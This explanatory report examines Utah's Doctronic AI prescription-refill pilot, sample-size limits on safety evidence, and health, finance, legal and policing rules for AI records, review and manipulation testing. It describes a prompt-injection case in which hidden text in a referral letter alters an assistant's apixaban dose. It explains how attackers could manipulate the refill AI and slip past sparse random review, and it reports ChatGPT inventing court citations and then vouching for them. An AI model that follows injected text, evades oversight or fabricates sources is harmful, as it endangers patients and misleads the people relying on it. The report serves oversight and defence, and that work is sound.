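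Doctronic says its AI agrees with human doctors 97% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains how the company's physicians arrived at this figure in the first five months of data. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out like this:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first physician agreed | 655 |
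| – first physician wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| – neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 280 |
| – physician thought this was right | 193 |
| – physician thought it was overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The 97% figure adds those that only the second physician accepted. Because the second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, this review could only raise the agreement rate. If a second physician had also read the 655 approvals and questioned 9% of them, another 59 renewals would have been in doubt. A more cautious count would require both physicians to agree. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the standard that Utah set for Legion.

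Utah told its medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that physician reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This offers some reassurance that the AI isn't unusually reckless. But the reviewers judged whether each renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new stomach ulcer, they wouldn't know about it either, and would agree with the AI.

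On 22 October 2026, the Utah public radio station KUER published newer data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. That is at most 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier data. The earlier figure may have left out requests that patients abandoned or that the system couldn't verify, but the published numbers don't show whether it did.

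Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. The company says there have been no adverse events. Both can be true because a physician who reviews a renewal before it goes out can stop it. Under the rules for phase three, physicians would have reviewed about one of those 13, and only after the patient could have picked up the drug.

So far, nearly all of this evidence comes from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun checking it with ten volunteer clinicians.

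### The dispute over phase three

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, since the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one, and that patients who keep refilling without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, gives the example of blood thinners, which are on the pilot's list and can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

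The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a fair description of phase one, but the board was worried about the AI authorising refills by itself, as planned for phase three. The department said that the AI must show consistent safety before each new phase, and that the department could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It also reminded the board that the board's role was advisory, so the doctors who objected could not stop the pilot.

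The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, objected in June that agreement rates alone don't show that an AI can safely work unsupervised. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed tests of whether the system misses important problems or wrongly approves refills, and it urged the board to oppose automatic renewal until that evidence exists. It also raised concerns about automation bias, which could inflate the agreement rate.

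The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals aren't very careful either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed out in a May memo that a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days for many drugs without asking the prescriber. The office also cited an estimate that failure to take prescribed medication is associated with 125,000 US deaths a year. But only some of those patients stopped because they couldn't get a renewal, so the pilot could prevent only a fraction of these deaths.

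The memo acknowledges that the comparison is weak. Pharmacists and emergency doctors at least speak to the patient in person. The pilot covers long-term illness, where a patient's history matters most, and a prescription database doesn't contain blood tests, blood pressure readings or a specialist's note to stop the drug. The office considered requiring access to the patient's health record but decided against it, partly because 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule could exclude the people the pilot might help most. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and let them decline both.

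Its main justification was that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, and Nonalgorithmic notes that both need blood tests to be used safely. It quotes researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

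The same memo proposed much tighter rules for some of the riskier drugs, including apixaban, the drug in the referral case. Before each refill, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days, the patient would see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that, and recent lab results would have to be on file. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and Perrone reports that a drug of this kind has since come off it. These rules put the physician's time where a mistake would do the most damage, but nobody has yet published results showing how well they work.

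Responsibility for mistakes was unclear too. Doctronic's terms of service said the company couldn't be liable for malpractice, and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The agreement requires a log of every decision point, but exempts the AI from the usual requirement to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. A patient who wanted to challenge a renewal might therefore depend on a log that the company holds.

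Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that Utah added three AI pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no harmful ones. The true rate of harmful renewals could still be above zero, because the sample might have been lucky. If the true rate is `p` and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in `n` cases is:

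`(1 − p)^n`

A clean sample of `n` items is still reasonably compatible with a rate `p` if the chance of drawing such a sample, `(1 − p)^n`, is at least 5%. Solving `(1 − p)^n = 0.05` puts the highest compatible rate at about `3/n`, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases reviewed, no errors | 95% upper limit | Possible harmful renewals per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
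| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |

So a perfect result in phase one would rule out a disastrous system but not one that harms one patient in a hundred. The first row is included because Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in phase two, while the agreement requires them to check every case. If they check 100 of the 1,000, the limit is ten times weaker.

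The limit is also correct only if reviewers catch every harmful renewal they see. If they miss half, 1,000 clean reviews provide only as much evidence as 500 perfect ones, and the upper limit doubles to 0.6%. The state could plant errors among the renewals to measure what share reviewers catch, then adjust the limit to match.

It also covers only the mix of drugs in the sample. If two of the 250 patients took flecainide, the sample provides almost no evidence about flecainide. A separate sample of 250 for each group of medicines would help a great deal, so it matters whether the rule applies to each group or to the whole pilot.

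In Utah, two physicians thought that 13 flagged renewals were wrong. If those 13 came from 600 that physicians reviewed, the observed rate is 2.2%, with a 95% upper limit of about 3.4%. Not all 13 would necessarily have harmed the patient.

Changing the system weakens the evidence further. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found 31% of its escalations too cautious. That would make the service more useful, but the old version sent those renewals to a physician, so the old sample doesn't include them as approvals. Similarly, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello has warned that once a buyer has accepted an AI product, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's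 AI prescribing pilot*. A state should restart at least part of the sampling count after each major change.

### Why the limit fails against an attacker

The rule of three works only if later cases resemble the ones in the sample. Ordinary patients' requests are similar enough from month to month for this to be roughly true, but an attacker chooses requests unlike any the system handles well.

Suppose a manipulation gets a dangerous renewal approved nine times out of ten, but nobody tries it on the first 1,250 patients. Physicians review every case and find nothing wrong. The 0.3% limit from phase two is correct for ordinary patients, but the attacker's success rate is 90%. An attacker can also wait until review is reduced, since the state has published the schedule.

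As with sampled logs, the random checks in phase three are more likely to reveal a large attack than a small one. If physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals, they have a 64% to 88% chance of seeing at least one of 20 manipulated renewals, but at most a 10% chance of seeing a manipulated renewal if there is only one.

The state knows the system has weaknesses of this kind. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, acknowledges the outside security test of Doctronic's chatbot. It concludes that the pilot's guardrails make harm to "typical users" much less likely. That may well be right, but the sample describes only typical users.

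To learn about attackers, the state would have to pay people to attack the system and count how often they succeed. If all of 250 independent attempts failed, the rule of three would again give an upper limit of 1.2% on the success rate, but only for attacks like the ones they tried. Real attackers can see what fails and try something else, which worked well in Sakib's experiment. Fixed limits, such as the list of permitted drugs, don't depend on sampling, so they hold however unusual the request is. For a drug on the list, such as apixaban, the remaining protection is a physician who checks the patient's actual condition before the renewal goes out.

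## What do health laws and accreditors require?

Utah could write its own conditions for Doctronic because it had waived some of its usual rules for the pilot. Most other health assistants fall under general laws, many of them older than language models. Hospitals also get non-binding guidance. As of December 2026, several of the rules that would fit AI assistants best are still proposals or laws whose duties haven't started.

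### Access logs under HIPAA

HIPAA is the main US law on the privacy and security of health data. Its Security Rule applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. The rule's "audit controls" standard requires these organisations to have a way to record and examine activity in any system that holds or uses electronic patient data. Another provision requires them to review those records regularly.

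The rule dates from 2003 and doesn't list which events to record. A log showing that the assistant opened the referral letter at 11:42 would probably comply, even without the letter's text or the draft order. The rule requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, but doesn't make clear whether that includes raw logs.

Hospitals must also assess the risks to their patient data. One clear risk is that an attacker gets an assistant to send out records. A wrong dose introduced by prompt injection fits the rule less well, because the rule protects data from unauthorised changes, and the doctor who signed the apixaban order was authorised to sign it.

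In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a much stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule. Organisations would have to scan their systems for weaknesses every six months and hire experts every year to try to break in, which is called a penetration test. HHS planned to finish the rule in May 2026. It has since moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are only estimates and that the existing rule applies in the meantime.

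The update may never take effect in its present form. In December 2025, a coalition of more than 100 health organisations asked HHS to withdraw it, partly because of the work it would create (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). EHR companies also object that it would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any (EHR Association, *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”*, 2026). But the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which led to the largest breach of health data in US history, has created pressure to go ahead.

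Even the stricter rule might do little to prevent prompt injection. A hospital could probably satisfy it with a penetration test of its network that never checks whether an AI assistant follows instructions hidden in a referral letter.

HHS did finish a different HIPAA rule, easily confused with this one, in November 2026. That rule concerns privacy and gives organisations 15 days to answer patients' requests for their records, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026).

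### What EHR software must log and disclose

The federal government also certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the criteria affect most products. Two of the criteria require certified software to keep an ordinary audit log and protect it from tampering.

Hospitals nearly lost that guarantee. In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the programme, proposed dropping both criteria (*HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*). The final rule of October 2026, known as HTI-5, removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of the proposed 34. It keeps all 13 privacy and security criteria, including the two on audit logs. Gayed (2026) reports in an investor newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, that small and rural providers had been the most worried because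 they have the least bargaining power to get such features written into a contract.

HTI-5 does remove the programme's main rule on AI. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover, including who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, its known risks and how well it performs. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks, and certifiers could check that they were watching for declining accuracy (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). These duties end when HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, the date given in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

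ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these labels, that producing them discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms should be handled by the FDA and under a federal anti-discrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters replied that the labels were always meant mainly for the people who decide whether a hospital buys a tool and who check it afterwards, rather than for clinicians.

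The commenters have the better argument. ONC kept the requirement for a tamper-resistant log but left disclosure of 31 facts about a model to contracts, and a hospital too small to negotiate for the log will also struggle to negotiate for the facts. But losing the label matters more for ordinary errors than for attacks, because the label covered a tool's training data and accuracy and didn't require the developer to test the tool with planted hostile text and report the result.

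### The FDA's independent-review test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and software can be a device. Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on how it interprets the exemption. The exemption is law, but the guidance is non-binding. In the current version, issued on 29 January 2026, the FDA (2026) explains four criteria, all of which software must meet to be exempt:

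1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and isn't meant to replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

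Small differences in function can decide whether the FDA regulates software. Software that summarizes a radiologist's written findings may not be regulated, but software that analyzes the scan itself is a medical device. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate a tool that estimates a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests, but it will regulate the same tool if it predicts whether heart trouble will occur within the next 24 hours.

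The 24-hour tool fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check an urgent recommendation. The FDA cites automation bias, which it says gets worse when people must act quickly. But the agency didn't say when a decision becomes time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

For decisions that aren't urgent, the guidance describes what a clinician needs for an independent review. The software should state its purpose, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs. It should explain in plain language how the developers built and tested it. For each patient, it should point out relevant unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

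The assistant in the referral case could plausibly pass this test. It read a letter, blood results and a guideline, none of which is an image or signal in the FDA's sense. It recommended only one dose, which would normally fail the third criterion. But the FDA says it won't enforce its rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Only one dose of apixaban suits this patient. The weakest point is that the assistant drafted the order itself, which the FDA might treat as directing the doctor.

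On the fourth criterion, the doctor could open the guideline and the letter, and choosing a dose to prevent strokes isn't an emergency. In one example of exempt software, the FDA assumes that the professional will have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind a recommendation. The doctor spent 45 seconds, but the test depends on how urgent the decision is, not on how many drafts are waiting.

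It also depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a company doesn't have to show that they actually review the basis for the software's recommendations, or that they catch errors when they do. In the referral case, even a careful review might have missed the hidden line. The advice to point out unexpected inputs would have helped only if the software had detected the line.

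The exemption covers reminders, drug-interaction warnings and lists of treatment options. There is a reasonable case for it, because a long approval process for each of these would delay tools that prevent mistakes. But an assistant that meets the four criteria is also exempt from the FDA's security requirements and guidance for devices. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected devices have had to give the FDA a plan for handling security flaws, and separate FDA guidance recommends penetration tests.

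### Who may refuse care

California goes further than the federal government in restricting how health insurers use AI to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, AI and other software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

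SB 1120 also prohibits the software from basing its output only on data about groups of patients, requires the insurer to review the software's accuracy periodically, and allows state regulators to inspect it. An insurer can still let software approve treatment without human review.

Records from a Medicare pilot suggest how much such a rule can matter. The pilot, called WISeR, uses AI from six companies to screen requests for certain treatments in six states. The companies earn part of their pay from the money that refusals save. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. So of every 100 requests, the AI held back 38, and clinicians approved 22 of those. The AI may have been working as planned if it passed doubtful cases to clinicians, so the 22 aren't necessarily errors. But those 22 requests would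 not have been approved if the AI's answer had been final.

SB 1120 would be hard to enforce against a reviewer who signs without reading, because it sets no minimum review time and doesn't specifically require insurers to record how long each review took. Still, a process like the one ProPublica described at Cigna would be difficult to defend under the law. The law also doesn't cover employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, because federal law governs those plans.

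Another Californian law, AB 3030, has applied since January 2025 to clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must say that it was generated by AI and explain how to reach a person. Clinics can leave out this notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The exemption rewards review, but the law requires no evidence of how carefully the provider read the message, so a clinic could omit the notice even if the provider only glanced at the draft.

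Neither law would have applied to the apixaban order. SB 1120 covers insurers that wrongly withhold treatment, but the assistant in the referral case recommended too much treatment.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

Hospitals often care as much about their accreditor as about regulators. The Joint Commission accredits or certifies more than 22,000 US healthcare organisations, and its accreditation is one way for a hospital to qualify for Medicare payments. In September 2025 it joined the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, in publishing guidance on the responsible use of AI.

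The guidance has seven parts: governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. It advises hospitals to ask how a supplier tested a tool, check that it works on their own patients, and keep checking afterwards. It also encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent body so that others can learn from them.

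That last recommendation could help against attacks. If the clinic in the referral case sent letters to five hospitals, each might see only one odd dose, but a shared body could notice the pattern. However, a hospital can report only the problems it recognises.

The two organisations' guidance is voluntary and separate from the accreditation standards, so a hospital can disregard it and keep its accreditation. They also planned more detailed playbooks and an optional certification. The guidance's security recommendations are general, such as encryption, limits on access and regular assessments, and don't set a test for prompt injection.

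### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and five of its articles cover logs, human oversight and manipulation:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it |
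| 15 | Provider | Make it accurate, reliable and resistant to attempts to manipulate it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign trained overseers with real authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and to monitor the system once it is in use. It lists what the logs must contain for systems that recognise faces at a distance, including the input that led to a match, but it has no such list for medical assistants. A hospital could argue that an assistant's log is no use for identifying risks unless it includes the letter that the model processed. The supplier could reply that the article doesn't mention prompts or retrieved documents.

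Six months is also a short time to keep a record that may be needed for a late complaint. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit records for 180 days by default, which would fall slightly short of even the six-month minimum, since six months is at least 181 days. Other EU or national laws can require a longer period, and data protection law may call for a shorter one.

Article 14 addresses human weakness more explicitly than the other rules. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias and be free to disregard the system's output. Qazi's trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much. Article 26 adds that the hospital must give its overseers the necessary training, authority and support. A doctor with 45 seconds for each draft arguably lacks that support.

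Article 15 comes closest to requiring a defence against prompt injection. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the defences must cover poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. Hidden text in a referral letter seems to fit this description. The rule less clearly covers a patient who types a manipulative message into a clinic's chatbot, because the patient is an authorised user. It is also doubtful that this rule covers a false patient weight in the letter, but the article separately requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies in a system's surroundings, which might.

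None of these duties applies to high-risk medical systems yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which in health include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

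Stand-alone systems put on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless someone substantially modifies them later. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one has modified them. Suppliers often replace the language model inside a product, so how many products stay exempt will depend largely on whether that counts as a substantial modification.

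### The dispute over medical devices

Most decision support software counts as a medical device in the EU, and most such devices need approval from an independent body before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, needing this approval automatically makes them high-risk under the AI Act. An assistant that recommends a dose would normally be covered, but one that only turns speech into text might not be a device. The 2026 amendment also exempts some minor features inside devices, as long as a failure wouldn't endanger anyone's health.

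MedTech Europe, BVMed and other industry groups wanted to remove devices from the Act's direct requirements. The AI requirements would have applied only through the device laws, so manufacturers would have followed one set of rules and gone through one approval. The European Parliament proposed a similar change. Supporters mainly argued that the Act would regulate devices twice. Device makers already have to manage risks, test their software, protect it against intrusion and monitor its performance after sale, they said, and a second law on the same subjects adds paperwork without necessarily making anyone safer. The independent bodies that approve devices would also have to learn and apply both laws.

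The argument for keeping devices under the Act is that the older laws require secure and reliable software but have no equivalent of Article 12's automatic event logs or Article 14's provision on automation bias. Moving devices out would have left those points to later, device-specific rules. Until the EU wrote those rules, a hospital's diagnostic software would have been subject to lighter AI requirements than a company's recruitment software. The Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to keep devices under the Act.

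The industry did win a partial remedy. The European Commission can limit parts of the Act where the device laws already impose an equivalent duty. It has until 2 August 2028 to adopt the legal act that clarifies how this works, the same day the duties begin for devices. At worst, manufacturers would not learn which rules overlap until they already had to follow both.

The settlement may not last. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the device laws that would make them the main framework again, with the AI Act applying to devices only to a limited extent. A single approval could protect patients as well as two if the revised laws kept the requirements for logs and oversight by copying Articles 12, 14 and 15 of the AI Act. But if those requirements were left to later guidance, the industry would get its simpler process and hospitals would lose their clearest legal claim to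 an event log.

### The UK

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Software that diagnoses or recommends treatment usually counts as a medical device, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates. Suppliers to the NHS in England must also follow a clinical safety standard, DCB0129, and the organisations that use their software must follow a companion standard, DCB0160. Each side must list how the software could harm patients, explain how it has reduced those risks, and have a qualified clinician take responsibility for the assessment.

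A good assessment of the referral assistant would include the risk of hostile text in a letter and explain what stops that text from affecting an order. But neither standard mentions prompt injection, and both predate today's assistants, so an assessment will cover this risk only if someone thinks of it. NHS England's 2025 guidance on tools that write up consultations tells clinicians to check the drafts. It also warns that tools which summarise as well as transcribe are likely to count as medical devices.

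UK data protection law limits important decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", especially when they use health data. Signing without reading should not count as meaningful involvement, but a patient would need some record of what the reviewer did to prove that this had happened.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Testing against manipulation | Records of prompts and outputs | Human review |
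|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | Only as part of a general risk assessment | Activity logs; prompts not mentioned | Of the logs, not of AI outputs |
| Proposed HIPAA update | Proposal; July 2027 at the earliest | Yearly penetration test; injection not specified | Not specifically | No |
| EHR certification | Voluntary programme with binding criteria | No | Access and changes to charts only | No |
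| FDA exemption for decision support | Law, with non-binding guidance | No | No | Must be possible |
| California's SB 1120 | Binding on many insurers | No, only accuracy reviews | Open to inspection; prompts not mentioned | Required before refusing care as unnecessary |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Voluntary | General security assessments | Not specifically | Left largely to the hospital |
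| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Resistance required; test method not set | Event logs for six months; prompts not mentioned | Must be possible, by trained staff |
| NHS clinical safety standards | Binding in England | Only if the assessment identifies the risk | Not specifically | If the assessment calls for it |

No entry in the table clearly requires anyone to keep the model's whole input. A US hospital could therefore comply with every binding rule listed there that applies to it and still be unable to find the hidden line in the referral letter.

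The column on manipulation is nearly as empty. The EU will require resistance to attack, but European standards bodies haven't finished the standards that would define how much testing is enough, which was one reason for the delay. Until those standards exist, two suppliers could both claim to comply after very different tests, one using a list of stock commands and the other using attackers who reword their text after each failure. Kearns's filter would have looked much better in the first test than in the second.

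The rules on human review concern whether a person can check an output, or whether someone did. None requires a hospital to measure how many errors its reviewers miss, for instance by planting known errors in drafts. Two hospitals can therefore have identical paperwork even if doctors catch nine in ten bad drafts at one and only one in ten at the other.

General-purpose chatbots fall outside most of the table. In the FDA's view, software that gives medical recommendations to patients is a device, because the 2016 exemption covers only tools for professionals. But whether a product counts as medical depends largely on its intended use and how the company markets it, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. A company that sells a chatbot for general use, with a notice that it doesn't give medical advice, can argue that it isn't selling a medical product, even if many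 users ask about their medicines. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance covers only tools for professionals and leaves patient-facing ones to older policies.

HIPAA usually doesn't protect patients who give their data directly to a chatbot company, because the company isn't handling it for a hospital or insurer. In the EU, a chatbot is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. This is the Act's most explicit requirement to test a system by attacking it, but it covers large-scale dangers to society, not harms such as a wrong dose for one patient.

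So if the 83-year-old woman's daughter pastes the referral letter into a general chatbot and asks what dose her mother should take, the hidden line can affect the answer as it affected the hospital's draft. No doctor has to approve that answer, and no health rule in the table requires the company to keep a record of it.

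## What do finance, law, policing and hiring require?

California requires its police to keep the first draft of any report that AI helps to write, which no health rule clearly asks of a hospital. US brokerage firms have had to preserve their business messages since the 1930s, and judges fine lawyers who file citations that a chatbot invented. The four fields have quite different arrangements:

| Field | Records required | Who must check | Who answers for an error |
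|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (US brokers) | Business communications, for three years; regulators haven't decided whether prompts count | The firm's supervisors | The firm |
| Law (US) | No AI log | The lawyer, before filing | The lawyer who signs, and sometimes the law firm |
| Policing (California) | The AI's first draft and a short audit trail, for as long as the report | The officer who signs | The officer, who vouches for the facts |
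| Hiring (EU) | Event logs, from December 2027 | Someone with the power to change the decision | The employer, and the software's maker for its own duties |

### Finance: whether a prompt is a record

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires brokerage firms under Rule 17a-4 to keep for at least three years every communication they send or receive that relates to their "business as such". The current text is in *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A firm that stores these records electronically must either keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, detailed enough to recreate the original, or use storage that nobody can rewrite or erase. Either way, it needs a backup and must produce any record immediately when a regulator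 asks.

This goes further than a hash chain, which can reveal an edit but can't restore the original entry.

Nobody has settled whether the rule covers AI prompts and answers. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, imagine a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to write a supervision procedure. The firm adopts the procedure, which turns out to have gaps, and the officer has kept none of the conversation. The firm could argue that a prompt is a command to software, like a search query or a spreadsheet formula, and that firms don't have to keep those. It could also argue that compliance work isn't the firm's "business as such". The second argument has looked weak since February 2026, when Arete Wealth Management failed to persuade a federal court with a similar argument about text messages.

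But the exchange also looks a lot like correspondence, because the prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may read it. It would also show an investigator how much care went into the procedure. Comparing a prompt to a search query is reasonable when an employee is looking up a share price, but less so when the firm adopts the answer as its policy. Still, usefulness to investigators can't be the only test, because an employee's private rough notes would often be useful too.

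In November 2025 SIFMA, an industry trade association, asked the SEC to settle the matter by exempting the inputs and outputs of AI tools from the record-keeping rule, according to Gibson Dunn's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations for Brokers* (2025). SIFMA argued that the rule was meant for formal messages to clients, and that the SEC had stretched it by fining more than 100 firms a total of $2.2 billion over staff messages sent outside approved systems. The SEC's agenda listed two record-keeping proposals for October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). Neither seems to have come out by early December.

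In the meantime, *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) reports that firms are moving towards keeping the logs and that their lawyers advise them to. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, is less insistent. *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, says firms "may want to consider" keeping prompt and output logs and a record of the model version.

FINRA is much firmer about responsibility. It tells member firms that they answer for their communications whether a person or an AI wrote them, and that they must supervise a chatbot's messages to investors under the same rules as other messages.

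FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, covers agents in more detail. A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA suggests that firms keep agents out of systems that trade, make payments or change accounts, log their activity in detail, and decide who can shut them down. Some banks have also dealt with the problem of agents sharing a person's account. Saurack describes 134 "digital employees" at BNY, each with its own login and a human manager.

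### Law: checking before filing

Lawyers are in almost the opposite position, with strict duties to check AI output but no general duty to keep logs. The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, issued Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts and the supervision of staff among the opinion's main themes. Under the opinion, lawyers need to verify an AI tool's output independently, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form, and courts can separately punish false filings.

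The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of rulings on invented citations and other AI fabrications in court filings. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and was growing by several a day, so the total must be far higher now. Many of the filers had no lawyer, and the database can't include fabrications that nobody noticed.

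*Mata* also shows why a log can't replace a check. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. He later gave the court screenshots of the exchange, which helped explain how the false citation got into the brief. Searching for the case in a legal database would have stopped the error within minutes.

Courts can manage without AI logs because a brief contains what they need to check it. The judge and the opposing lawyers can look up each citation, and the opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to do so. A log would matter more for deciding whether a lawyer had lied or had merely been careless.

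Lawyers also have a reason not to keep an audit trail of prompts. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), which Diamond and Sheridan cite, a federal court decided that a defendant's documents from a generative AI system weren't privileged, even though his lawyer later received them, so prosecutors could use them. A lawyer's own work on an approved system may be better protected, but if a firm stores every prompt, an opponent may still try to obtain them.

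### Policing: keeping the first draft

Police reports are harder to check just by reading them, because they often describe events that only the officer and the suspect saw. Several companies sell software that drafts the report from body-camera recordings. The officer edits the draft and signs it.

The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also makes Tasers and body cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that Draft One didn't keep its original drafts. EFF called the technology "deliberately built to obscure" which parts of a report the AI wrote. Suppose a report describes a man reaching for his waistband, but the video shows that he didn't. The officer can blame the software, and without the original draft nobody can tell whether the software made the error.

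An Axon product manager had said publicly that the company chose not to store drafts because it wanted to spare police and prosecutors extra trouble over disclosure. This makes some sense, since officers have never had to save each version of a report they type themselves. But an officer who types a draft is its only author and can testify about it, whereas when software writes the first version, that draft may be the only evidence of who wrote what. Trouble over disclosure is also a poor reason to discard the draft, since prosecutors have to disclose evidence so that defendants can challenge it.

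California overrode that design choice with SB 524, in force since January 2026. Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, police agencies must:

- name the AI program in the report and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it
- have the officer sign that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true
- keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report
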